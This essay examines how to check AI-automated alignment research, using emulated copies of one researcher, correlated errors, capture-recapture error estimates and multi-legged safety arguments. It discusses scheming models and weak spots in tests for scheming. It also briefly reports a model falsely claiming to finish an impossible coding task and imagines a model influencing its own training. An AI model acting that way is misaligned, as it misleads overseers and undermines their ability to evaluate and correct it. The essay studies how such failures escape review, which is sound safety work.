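If a definition depends on what its author worries about, several authors with different worries could each write one. Joshua Clymer similarly suggests in *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025) that developers pick the most reasonable people from every ideological camp, train AIs to imitate them, and let the imitations do research and debate with each other for a long time. Clymer argues that if the imitations are faithful, trusting them is at least as good as trusting the people.

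That would be a clear improvement on a thousand copies of Bob, but human performance is a modest standard. A critic replying to Clymer thinks most groups of people asked to solve alignment would eventually drift into doing something else. Rival schools may also fail to settle their disputes. Clymer gives the example of a 2021 dispute between the alignment researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano over how suddenly AI would become powerful. Onlookers could follow the arguments and still not tell who was right.

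For the detector, the project doesn't need the schools to agree. Suppose three schools each write a threat model before seeing Bob's, and each collects 200 examples of the behaviour it fears. If the detector catches 90 percent of the examples from two schools but 15 percent from the third, whose members worry about omissions, a reader knows which worry the paper doesn't address. If it does well on all three sets, the choice of definition matters much less. The schools should include people from outside alignment, though, because rivals within a field often share the assumptions their argument depends on.

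### Errors that good motives don't prevent

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that judgements like these could ruin a plan to automate alignment research even if no AI sabotages it. In the plan they consider, each generation of AI agents helps to find out whether the next one is scheming, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Many pieces of research feed into an overall safety assessment, a judgement of how likely the new system is to be safe. If that likelihood is high enough, developers deploy the new system, which then helps to assess its successor.

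Bowkis and colleagues set sabotage aside, so their argument applies fairly directly to Bob, whose motives people have reason to trust. It concerns tasks that lack clear criteria for success. Some of these are easy to supervise anyway. For example, people reliably recognise a bus in a photograph, even though nobody can write down exactly what makes it a bus. On the tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues, human judgement is systematically flawed, so checkers tend to be wrong in the same direction.

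Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that a medium called the luminiferous aether carried light waves, despite a lack of evidence for it. They gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Physics could recover because people kept testing its ideas and the error did little harm in the meantime. An alignment project may not be able to recover this way, because an overly optimistic assessment could lead developers to use a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

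Errors can enter in two ways. First, a single piece of research may be wrong, most likely because somebody misjudged what a proxy shows. Researchers can't safely provoke real harm, so they study proxies such as honesty tests, deliberately flawed models and signals inside networks, and then judge what the results imply. Bob's 95 percent on staged lies is one such result. Second, every paper may be right within its stated uncertainty, but somebody may combine the papers as if their uncertainties were independent.

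Bowkis and colleagues mention another hard judgement, how to steer a body of research. Suppose the copies write 1,000 sound papers on detecting false statements and none on detecting omissions. A reviewer who read the papers one at a time would find nothing wrong. An outsider might quickly notice the gap from the titles alone, but the copies could reasonably reply that they had done the most important work first, and nobody can rerun the year with other priorities to check whether they were right.

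### Five reasons, applied to Bob

Human research contains errors of judgement too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect errors in AI research to be harder to spot. They have ordinary AI agents in mind, and the reasons don't all apply equally to a faithful copy of a person.

They point out that developers train AI on human approval, which removes only the errors people notice. In the figures they cite, GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished an impossible coding task in 29 percent of samples. A faithful copy of Bob would say that the task was impossible. A brain emulation would have had no such training, though Bob spent a career learning what referees like. An imitation built on a language model is more likely to have this problem, because the base model has probably already had a good deal of approval training. A project could also reintroduce the problem by accident, for instance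 by retraining the copies on reviewers' scores or keeping whichever version of Bob gets the most papers accepted.

AI agents may also make mistakes that no human would. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that saves a test for scheming in a file called `scheming_test.py`, where the model under test can read the name. Bob wouldn't do that, so this reason applies to his copies only where they imitate him poorly. Human mistakes can still be hard to catch. A reviewer may recognise them more readily than ones no human would make, but is also more likely to make them, and might well have collected the lies as Bob did.

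Some solutions may rest on arguments that humans can't follow. This should hardly matter at first, since the copies begin with Bob's concepts and Bob can explain himself to his colleagues. But thousands of copies that read mainly each other's work for the equivalent of a century might well later develop a theory that no living person has time to learn, even if Bob could have taken each step in it.

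The volume of AI research is a problem no matter who writes it. Copies that write a paper an hour produce 8,760 a year. With that many papers, reviewers are under pressure to hurry, and the papers can depend on one another in many more ways without anyone noticing.

The remaining reason is that AI agents share weights, training processes and data, so their work is more closely correlated than the work of a human field. This applies at least as strongly to Bob's copies, which share everything that copies of one AI model share and have also had the same teachers and career. A general model has at least been trained on the work of Bob's critics and might argue their side if instructed to, although Nogueira and colleagues' results suggest that new instructions don't change its errors much. Bowkis and colleagues add that human reviewers also share biases, as do papers that use the same methods.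 If the reviewers come from Bob's school, all of these correlations bias the review in the same direction.

An emulation of a person therefore seems to have advantages over an ordinary AI agent in dealing with errors in a single paper, but it has much less of an advantage in judging what the papers show together.

### Ten papers that share an assumption

Bowkis and colleagues describe a case in which an AI agent writes ten papers, and each gives some evidence that the next model isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the combined evidence is strong. But they might all assume the same theory of how language models work, and then the true risk could be much higher than it looks.

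Some invented numbers illustrate how much higher. Suppose a decision-maker who hasn't read any of the papers thinks the next model is equally likely to be scheming or not. Each paper reports a test that gives a reassuring result 90 percent of the time if the model isn't scheming and 30 percent of the time if it is, so a reassuring result divides the odds of scheming by three. All ten results are reassuring. If the tests are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 3¹⁰, or 1 to 59,049.

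Now suppose that all ten tests rely on one assumption, which has a probability c of being false. If it is false, the tests can't distinguish a scheming model from any other, and they come out reassuring 90 percent of the time either way. After n reassuring papers, the odds of scheming are

c + (1 − c)/3ⁿ.

The second term soon becomes negligible, but the first doesn't change however many papers the copies write. The table uses c = 0.1.

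| Reassuring papers | Probability of scheming, if the papers are independent | Probability of scheming, if they share the assumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 25% | 29% |
| 2 | 10% | 17% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 9.4% |
| 10 | 0.002% | 9.1% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 9.1% |

The first three papers provide almost all the useful evidence. An eleventh paper from the copies would not noticeably change the risk. An equally informative eleventh paper from an outsider, if it did not rely on the assumption, would lower the risk from 9.1 to 3.2 percent. Testing the assumption could lower the risk further. If the test reduced the chance that the assumption is false from 10 to 1 percent, the risk after the original ten papers would be about 1 percent.

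The calculation is harsh, because a false assumption may weaken a test without making it worthless. A bigger problem is that somebody has to estimate c. If Bob's copies have never seriously doubted the assumption, they may put the chance that it is false at one in 10,000 and, with correct arithmetic, report a risk of scheming of about 0.01 percent from the same ten papers. If the assumption is one of Bob's blind spots, they will leave it out of the calculation.

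Bowkis and colleagues warn that dependence between papers can be complicated. As with the three imaginary reviewers, a group of papers can be linked even when no two of them are. The links can also change suddenly. If the next model learns to influence its own training, every paper that dismissed this possibility becomes unreliable at the same time.

Writing down the shared assumptions should help. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing from the safety case literature, where engineers draw networks showing which pieces of evidence depend on which others. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes listing and justifying "felicitous falsehoods", simplifications that aren't strictly true but may be true enough for the decision at hand. The person making the decision also records what they don't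 understand and whether it matters.

Barrett and colleagues tried their method on two cases, one of them a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write its code. They found that looking for simplifications changed the design of the system as well as the paperwork. They also devised tests of whether a decision-maker understands the argument, but haven't yet tried them. For the emulation plan, someone other than the copies should draw up the list, because Bob's copies would leave off entries like "the normal way to get a lie is to ask for one".

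### Smaller questions and fewer papers

Another approach is to break a hard judgement into smaller ones that people can make more reliably. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this removes the difficulty. Experts could easily disagree about the smaller questions too, such as how relevant an experiment on a deliberately flawed model is to whether the next model is scheming. Breaking the question up still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research. Carlsmith mentions a 2020 experiment by the research organisation Ought in which splitting up coding tasks was less efficient than letting one person do them. If Bob's copies write the list of smaller questions, it will also leave out any question that Bob would never ask, however well other people answer the rest.

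Someone then has to combine the answers. Suppose an assessment gives four separate reasons to think a model is safe, and judges find that each has a 5 percent chance of being wrong. The chance that all four are wrong is one in 160,000 if they are independent and one in 20 if they are always wrong together. Even if the judges have assessed each reason perfectly, they may not know which figure is closer to the truth.

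According to Bowkis and colleagues, debate between AIs has the same weakness. It reduces a claim to a deductive argument, so that a judge can decide it by examining one disputed step. A safety assessment instead combines many probabilities, and the debaters would have to argue about how those probabilities are linked. That may be possible, and a debater who doesn't share Bob's views could at least raise the ten papers' common assumption. Two copies of Bob probably wouldn't dispute it, so the judge would never hear of it.

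A less familiar proposal from Bowkis and colleagues is to condense the research. Every so often, an AI would write a handful of new papers to convey what a much larger collection had established. A separate AI would read only the new papers and try to predict the conclusions of the old ones, and the condensed version would be judged by how accurate those predictions were. Five papers at 16 hours each would take a reviewer two weeks, whereas a year's output from the copies would take about 140,000 hours.

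This seems a promising way to use scarce reviewers, and it is better than letting the copies pick their five favourite papers. However, the score rewards the new papers for helping an AI predict the old conclusions, whether or not those conclusions are right. If that AI is another copy of Bob, it can fill any gap with Bob's assumptions, so the condensed papers can leave those assumptions out and still score well. An AI unrelated to Bob would need them spelled out, as a human reviewer would.

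### The exchange over Leike's essay

Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, is more optimistic, and argues in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that the problem looks increasingly solvable. His best evidence comes from automated auditing, in which one AI puts a model in a tempting situation, such as an imminent shutdown, and another judges how it behaves. By this measure, which he calls very imperfect, Anthropic's models improved a great deal between May and November 2025 through fairly simple changes to their training.

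Leike accepts many of Bowkis and colleagues' concerns. His team spent much of 2025 on hard tasks without clear criteria and made little progress. But he thinks automated alignment research may be able to proceed without solving them. Many areas already have a number to improve, such as the audit score or the share of the performance gap recovered in weak-to-strong training. Where an AI lacks good research taste, people could train it on examples of good taste, or let it try many ideas, filter the results and repeat the most interesting experiments several times. He also says that decisions about taste take up only a small part of his field's time.

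A reply posted under the essay argues that science is reliable because different groups make different mistakes and criticise each other, not because individual scientists have excellent judgement. A field staffed by one model, or a few related ones, would lose that variety and mutual criticism. The reply adds that researchers use judgement all the time, even in choosing what to plot, so it can't be confined to a few decisions that people could check separately. It also predicts that human feedback will become a poorer guide as models overtake the people who give it.

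Leike agreed that correlated errors were a worry. He expects people to keep evaluating the important results for some time and, when they find a shared error, to correct it through the models' instructions. He also thinks most of the small judgement calls don't matter much, and that a human-level AI can learn from human researchers without having to go far beyond them.

For an emulated researcher, Leike's last point is strong, because the copies start with a human expert's judgement and don't have to learn it from ratings. His suggestion for correcting shared errors would also work well on copies if somebody notices the error. But his ways of making up for poor taste help much less if the copies apply them, because the copies would filter the results by Bob's standards and repeat the detector experiment with instructed lies.

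Leike may well be right that most small decisions are harmless, but nobody can tell in advance which ones aren't. For example, the decision Bob's copies made about how to collect their lies would have looked harmless at the time.

Decision-makers could make false confidence less likely by giving less weight to any research that AI produced. The main drawback would then be waste, since a thousand papers might count for no more than ten. People readily discount work they half distrust, but they may find it harder to discount Bob's, because the project chose to copy him for his unusual trustworthiness.

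## Assigning claims to checks within a budget

Checking all six claims in the lie detector paper would take about 135 hours of expert time and cost roughly $20,000. The table shows one way to divide the work. Asterisks mark guesses, and the other figures are the estimates given earlier for each check. The money column covers model fees and expert time at $150 an hour. Computing is extra, but should cost little except perhaps for claim 5.

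| Claim | Check that can catch an error | What it would miss | Expert hours | Money | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. The detector classifies 95 percent of the test answers correctly | An outsider runs it on new answers | Effects too small to measure, such as the forty leaked answers | 8* | $1,200* | Days* |
| 2. The code does what the text says | Unrelated AI models read and run the code, and a person judges their objections | Faults that every model misses | 2.5 | $390 | A day* |
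| 3. A theorem bounds the error rate | An outsider writes the formal statement, and a proof kernel checks the proof | Assumptions that are false of real models | 16* | $2,400* | Days |
| 4. The detector responds to deception itself | An outsider designs the four-group experiment | Rival explanations that the outsider didn't think of | 40 | $6,000 | Weeks |
| 5. It will work on the next, larger model | An outsider tests a registered prediction on the largest existing model, which the copies haven't used | Rare failures, and kinds that first appear in the next model | 20* | $3,000* | Weeks*, and a direct test must wait for the next model |
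| 6. The definition covers the behaviour that matters | Three living reviewers from other fields read the paper | Worries that none of the three has | 48 | $7,200 | Weeks* |

Claims 4 to 6 account for four-fifths of the effort. Checking every paper this way would take nearly 600 full-time experts, each working 2,000 hours a year, if the copies write one paper an hour. Safety engineers are used to putting a lot of work into checks. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) mentions a Paris railway system with about 20,000 lines of safety-critical code that took 100 person-years of safety assurance. But experts on lie detectors are scarce, so somebody has to decide which checks to leave out.

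### Who splits the paper into claims

The copies shouldn't make that decision. If asked to list the paper's claims, they would probably give claims 1, 2, 3 and 5, which look like results. Claim 4 may appear only in the phrase "lie detector" and claim 6 only as a definition, and Bob sees nothing doubtful in either. The outside checkers could then check four claims well, pass them all, and never look at the instruction to lie.

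An outsider can start instead from a decision that depends on the paper. Suppose a developer wants to use the detector to monitor the next model. For each claim, the outsider asks whether the developer should still go ahead if that claim were false. If claim 3 were false, the developer would lose a guarantee but could still rely on test results, so checking the theorem can wait. The monitoring might be worthless if claim 4, 5 or 6 were false.

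This exercise can also reveal a claim the paper never states. For example, monitoring is practical only if a reasonable fraction of the flagged answers are worth investigating, which may not be true if deception is as rare as one answer in a thousand.

It would be safer to have two outsiders do this separately and combine their lists, since a claim missing from the list gets no check. At two hours each, they would cost $600.

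The list also helps show where more evidence would matter. The chance that at least one claim is false can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, however the claims are related. Suppose the developer puts the chance of error at 1 percent for claim 1, 30 percent for claim 4, and 20 percent each for claims 5 and 6. The sum is 71 percent, and even perfect evidence for claim 1 would lower it by only one percentage point. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, also use an argument's breakdown into claims to assess confidence in the whole.

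### Cheap checks first, with a reserve

If a serious fault sends the paper back to the copies, it makes sense to look first for faults that are cheap to find. More exactly, the average cost is lowest if the project divides each check's chance of finding such a fault by the check's cost, then runs the checks from the highest ratio to the lowest. This assumes that one check's result doesn't change another's chance of finding a fault.

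Suppose the AI review of the code costs $390 and has a 10 percent chance of finding a serious fault, while the four-group experiment costs $6,000 and has a 40 percent chance. If the second check runs only when the first finds no serious fault, starting with the AI review costs an average of $390 plus 90 percent of $6,000, or $5,790. Starting with the experiment costs an average of $6,000 plus 60 percent of $390, or $6,234.

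Some cheap checks also bear on claims that are expensive to test. For instance, asking a psychologist how they would collect lies would cost about $150 and might reveal the fault in claim 4 before anyone designs an experiment.

However, a project that always starts with cheap checks, such as rerunning code, may run out of money before it reaches claims 4 and 6, because there is always more code to rerun. The project should set aside expert hours for the interpretive and conceptual claims at the start, and not spend them on anything else.

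It also has to choose which papers the experts read. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives a formula for what happens to the rest. Let π be the share of papers with a serious error, b the share that the experts read, and R the share of the faulty papers that are among those they read. The error rate among the unread papers is then

π(1 − R)/(1 − b).

Suppose a fifth of the papers are faulty and the experts can read a tenth. If they pick papers at random, R is also a tenth on average, and a fifth of the unread papers are faulty. If AI reviewers can point the experts to half of the faulty papers, the share of unread papers that are faulty falls to 11 percent.

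That works only for faults the AI reviewers can recognise. A paper whose only fault is one of Bob's blind spots may look unusually clean, so the experts would be less likely to read it than if they had chosen at random. Some of the papers they read should therefore be chosen at random from those that nobody flagged.

### More copies or one outsider

Suppose the project has $6,000 left to spend on a batch of 20 papers, in which the copies made 200 errors. As in the earlier illustration, 95 percent of the errors are slips, 5 percent are blind spots, and each copy misses a tenth of the slips. Two copies have already read every paper, so about 2 slips and all 10 blind-spot errors remain.

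One option is to have more copies read the papers. Each copy takes three hours per paper, which costs $12 at the $4 an hour that AI agents cost in Anthropic's August study, and raises one new false alarm. Somebody other than the copies then spends 15 minutes dealing with it, which costs $37.50. Each extra reading therefore costs about $50, three-quarters of which is for handling the false alarm.

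The other option is to hire an outsider who misses 40 percent of errors of every kind. This person takes two hours and raises two false alarms per paper, so each paper costs $375. These figures are invented, and they leave out the time needed to confirm real errors.

| How the project spends about $6,000 | Slips caught | Blind-spot errors caught | False alarms | Errors left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
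| Six more copies read all 20 papers | 1.9 | 0 | 120 | 10.0 |
| One more copy reads all 20, and the outsider reads 13 | 1.8 | 3.9 | 46 | 6.2 |
| The outsider reads 16 papers | 0.9 | 4.8 | 32 | 6.2 |

The first extra copy catches 1.7 slips for $990, or about $580 each, whereas the outsider costs about $1,050 per error caught. A second extra copy would cost about $5,800 per slip, because there are hardly any slips left to find. The last two plans leave the same number of errors, but the outsider-only plan is probably better because it removes more of the errors that further copies can't find.

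False alarms can also add errors to the papers. Suppose the person who judges the false alarms wrongly upholds 5 percent of them, and each mistake replaces a correct claim with an incorrect one. Six extra copies would then remove about two errors and add six, while the outsider would remove 5.7 and add 1.6.

The comparison assumes that the outsider shares none of Bob's blind spots. If the outsider shared about four-fifths of them, spending the $6,000 either way would catch about the same number of errors. One of Bob's former students might well share that many.

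### Planted errors

After the checks, a decision-maker will want to know how many errors are left. One way to estimate this is to plant errors, as in the peer review trials. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, trace the method's use in software to a 1972 proposal by Mills.

Suppose an outsider plants 20 errors in a paper, and the reviewers find 12 of them along with 9 real ones. They caught 60 percent of the planted errors. If they caught real errors at the same rate, the paper had about 15, and about 6 remain. But with a sample of only 20, this result is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from 36 to 81 percent, so the paper could have had anywhere from 11 to 25 real errors.

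The bigger problem is that the planted errors may not resemble the real ones. Briand and colleagues cite an argument that errors planted by programmers are much easier to find than natural ones. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) describes a typical set of planted errors for testing AI reviewers. In one example, the original paper reports a speed-up of 2.25 times, and the altered version gives 2.5 in one place and 2.25 in another. A careful reader can catch this by comparing the two passages. Nothing in Bob's paper contradicts his method of collecting lies, so a low miss rate on such contradictions is very weak evidence about claim 4.

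It is better to plant mistakes that people have really made. The experimenters who produced Briand and colleagues' data put errors that had occurred during development back into requirements documents. For Bob, the best source is mistakes that other people found in his published work.

The project should also calculate a separate miss rate for each kind of claim. If a group of reviewers catches nine of ten planted coding errors and one of ten planted errors of interpretation, its overall miss rate is 50 percent. That figure greatly overstates the chance of missing an error in claim 2 and greatly understates it for claim 4.

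### Estimating errors from overlap

Capture–recapture can estimate the total number of errors without planting any. Biologists use it to count animals by catching, marking and releasing one group, then later catching a second group to see how many have marks. In *Cardinalities in proofreading*, Klazar (2025) discusses the same idea for errors in a text, an application he attributes to the mathematician George Pólya.

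Let n₁ and n₂ be the numbers of errors that two reviewers find, m the number that both find, and N the unknown total. The second reviewer finds a share m/n₁ of the errors that the first one found. If the reviewers are independent and all errors are equally easy to find, this should be close to n₂/N, the second reviewer's share of all errors. Setting the two equal gives

N ≈ n₁n₂/m.

If one reviewer finds 12 errors and another finds 10, with 6 in common, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6, or 20. Together they have found 12 + 10 − 6, or 16, so about 4 remain.

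Now suppose two copies of Bob each find 12 errors, with 11 in common. The estimate is 144/11, or about 13, and they have found 13 between them, so no errors seem to remain. But the copies overlap so much because they notice the same things, and the formula leaves out errors that neither copy could ever find. With the proportions in the earlier illustration, the estimate would average 95 percent of the true total, because it would count only the slips. Once the copies had found all the slips, a reader would conclude that no errors remained.

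The estimate is too low when errors that are hard for one reviewer to find also tend to be hard for the other. It can also be too high. If a psychologist finds 8 errors in Bob's paper, a statistician finds 7, and only one error is on both lists, the formula gives 56, but the overlap may be small because they looked for different things. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal*, a 2026 study of cancer research papers, found that AI models tended to name the same limitations, whereas experts named different, complementary ones. The formula would therefore tend to make the models' reviews look more complete than the experts', even if both had missed just as much.

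Song's experiment with AI reviewers gives a rough idea of how far off the estimate can be. Claude Opus 4.6 found 56 of the 150 planted errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common. From these counts, the formula gives a total of 102, about a third too low. Two reviews by Claude Opus 4.6 overlapped more, and the formula gives about 70. Using a different model for the second review reduced the underestimate, but much of it remained.

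### The record in software inspection

Software engineers have tested capture–recapture on human inspectors too. Briand and colleagues used NASA professionals' inspections of eight requirements documents, each with 15 to 29 known errors. For each document, they formed every possible group of two to six of its inspectors and compared the groups' estimates with the true number of errors.

The estimates were usually too low. With two inspectors, the median estimate from n₁n₂/m was 45 percent below the true number of errors, so a document with 29 errors would seem to have 16. More complex formulas account for some errors being harder to find than others, but none was accurate and stable enough to be useful with fewer than four inspectors. With four or more, the team recommended one of these formulas, the jackknife estimator.

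Briand and colleagues found that, for groups of two and three, multiplying the estimates by a correction factor from past inspections didn't fix their tendency to be too low on average. The size of the underestimate varied from document to document, so estimates that had been far too low were still too low, and those that had been about right became too high. The choice of formula is also unsettled. *The effect of the number of inspectors on the defect estimates* (2008) used data from 73 inspectors and recommended a different group of estimators over the jackknife.

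A rough estimate can still help with a yes-or-no decision. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, simulated code inspections under 48 sets of conditions and asked whether the estimate led to the right decision about inspecting the code again. The best formula for two inspectors was a small-sample version by Chapman,

(n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1,

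which gives 19.4 instead of 20 in the example above. Using it led to better decisions than never inspecting again, which was the usual practice. El-Emam and Laitenberger also cite a review that found that inspections catch only 57 percent of errors on average, so a second inspection is often worthwhile.

This suggests using at least four reviewers for Bob's papers, none of them copies, and treating the resulting estimate as a minimum. A high estimate is a good reason to keep looking, but because the true figure may be higher than estimated, a low estimate is only weak support for stopping.

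### Papers that nobody flagged

The same reasoning applies to a whole collection of papers. In *Multi-Agent Screening*, Chang and Zhang (2026) study AI agents that choose which items a human expert will judge, and prove that agreement among agents using the same representation can't show whether they are right, however many there are. If an item picked by one agent is at least as likely as other items to be picked by another, the overlap between their choices gives a minimum for the number they missed. Only a check of the items that no agent picked can measure that number without assumptions about the agents.

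In their worked example, three AI reviewers nominate 200 of 1,000 conference submissions, and experts accept 120 of those. Each reviewer was the only one to nominate 30 of the accepted papers, each pair shared 6 that the third didn't nominate, and all three nominated the other 12. Among the accepted papers that the third reviewer didn't nominate, the first two each found 30 alone and had 6 in common. All three therefore missed at least 30 × 30/6, or 150, acceptable papers, more than the 120 they found.

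The conference has the budget for 200 more expert readings. A fourth AI reviewer of the same kind can be expected to find at most 30 more acceptable papers. If experts instead read a random 192 of the 800 papers that nobody nominated, they can estimate how many acceptable papers the reviewers missed to within 50, with 95 percent confidence. They should also find at least 36 acceptable papers in that sample. But the sample uses nearly the whole budget, while the fourth reviewer might need far fewer expert readings.

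The same arithmetic applies to Bob's papers, with the AI reviewers nominating those that seem faulty. The sample doesn't have to grow much with the collection. If the reviewers flagged a fifth of a year's 8,760 papers, reading about 240 of the rest would be enough to estimate, to within five percentage points, the share of all papers that have a fault the reviewers missed. At two hours per paper, that would cost about $72,000. Outsiders have to do the reading, and even they will count only the faults they can recognise.

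### Two arguments for one claim

A project that knows how good each check is still has to work out how much confidence the combined results justify. Safety engineers have studied this problem for two-legged arguments, in which two separate lines of reasoning support the same claim. For example, a British military standard suggested basing one leg on logical proof and the other on testing.

Bloomfield and Littlewood consider the claim that a protection system fails less than once in 1,000 times it has to act. If the system passes 4,603 tests without a failure, engineers can be 99 percent confident in the claim, provided the tests resemble real use. If they are only 99 percent sure that the tests resemble real use, and cautiously count the claim as false if they don't, their doubt about the claim roughly doubles, from 1 percent to 2 percent. Further tests of the same kind can never bring that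 doubt below 1 percent.

If a is the doubt that remains when a leg's assumptions are true, and p is the chance that they are false, the total doubt is at most a(1 − p) + p. The table uses 10 percent for both, except that a is zero for a valid proof. The last row applies Bloomfield and Littlewood's formula to a case they didn't calculate.

| Argument | Chance that both legs' assumptions are false | Confidence in the claim |
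| --- | --- | --- |
| One testing leg | | 81% |
| One proof leg | | 90% |
| Two testing legs | 1% | 89.1% |
| Two testing legs | 5% | 85.5% |
| Two testing legs | 10% | 81% |
| Testing and proof | 1% | 98.1% |
| Testing and proof | 10% | 90% |

A second leg helps a lot if its assumptions can hold when the first leg's fail. If the two sets of assumptions always fail together, using both legs is no better than using the better one alone.

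Bob's copies might offer their test result and their theorem as two separate lines of evidence that the detector gets at most 7.7 percent of answers wrong in use. Both assume that answers in use resemble the test answers, and the theorem takes the test result as its starting point, so the two are less independent than a test and a proof might appear. A test on lies that nobody asked for would be a much better second line of evidence, because it doesn't rely on Bob's way of collecting lies.

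### When good news lowers confidence

In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) built a more detailed model of testing and proof. In their model, the specification of what the software should do may be wrong, and so may the oracle, which decides whether the software passed each test. These two hidden faults tend to occur together because people who misunderstand the system are likely to get both wrong.

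In one example, either leg alone leaves 12 percent doubt about the claim, and both together leave 4.5 percent. In another, confidence starts at 80 percent. A successful proof alone raises it to 96.6 percent, and 10,006 failure-free tests alone raise it to 99.96 percent. Together they raise it to only 96.7 percent, so someone who had already seen the tests would become less confident on learning that the proof had also succeeded.

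This happens because the proof's success is evidence about the specification as well as the software. The assessor thinks software is rarely perfect, so a proof against a correct specification should succeed less than 1 percent of the time. But the model is built on the cautious assumption that any software will pass against a wrong specification. A success therefore raises the probability that the specification is wrong from 0.04 percent after the tests to 3.7 percent. If the specification is wrong, the oracle probably is too, so the tests may have provided very little evidence.

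Littlewood and Wright searched for extreme cases like this one, and they doubt that some of its numbers are realistic. They leave open whether real experts' beliefs would ever produce such a result. The reasoning still applies to any check that might pass everything.

Suppose outside reviewers have read 500 of Bob's papers and found no serious fault. The project was initially 95 percent sure that the reviewers were alert, and had good reason to think that 1 percent of the papers were seriously faulty. If alert reviewers catch 60 percent of such faults, they would have only about a 5 percent chance of finding none in 500 papers, while inattentive reviewers would certainly find none. The project should now be only about 48 percent sure that the reviewers are alert.

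Planted errors can help settle the question. If the reviewers caught 18 of 20 planted errors during the same run, they were clearly paying attention, and serious faults are probably rarer than expected. If they caught only two, their review provides almost no information about the 500 papers.
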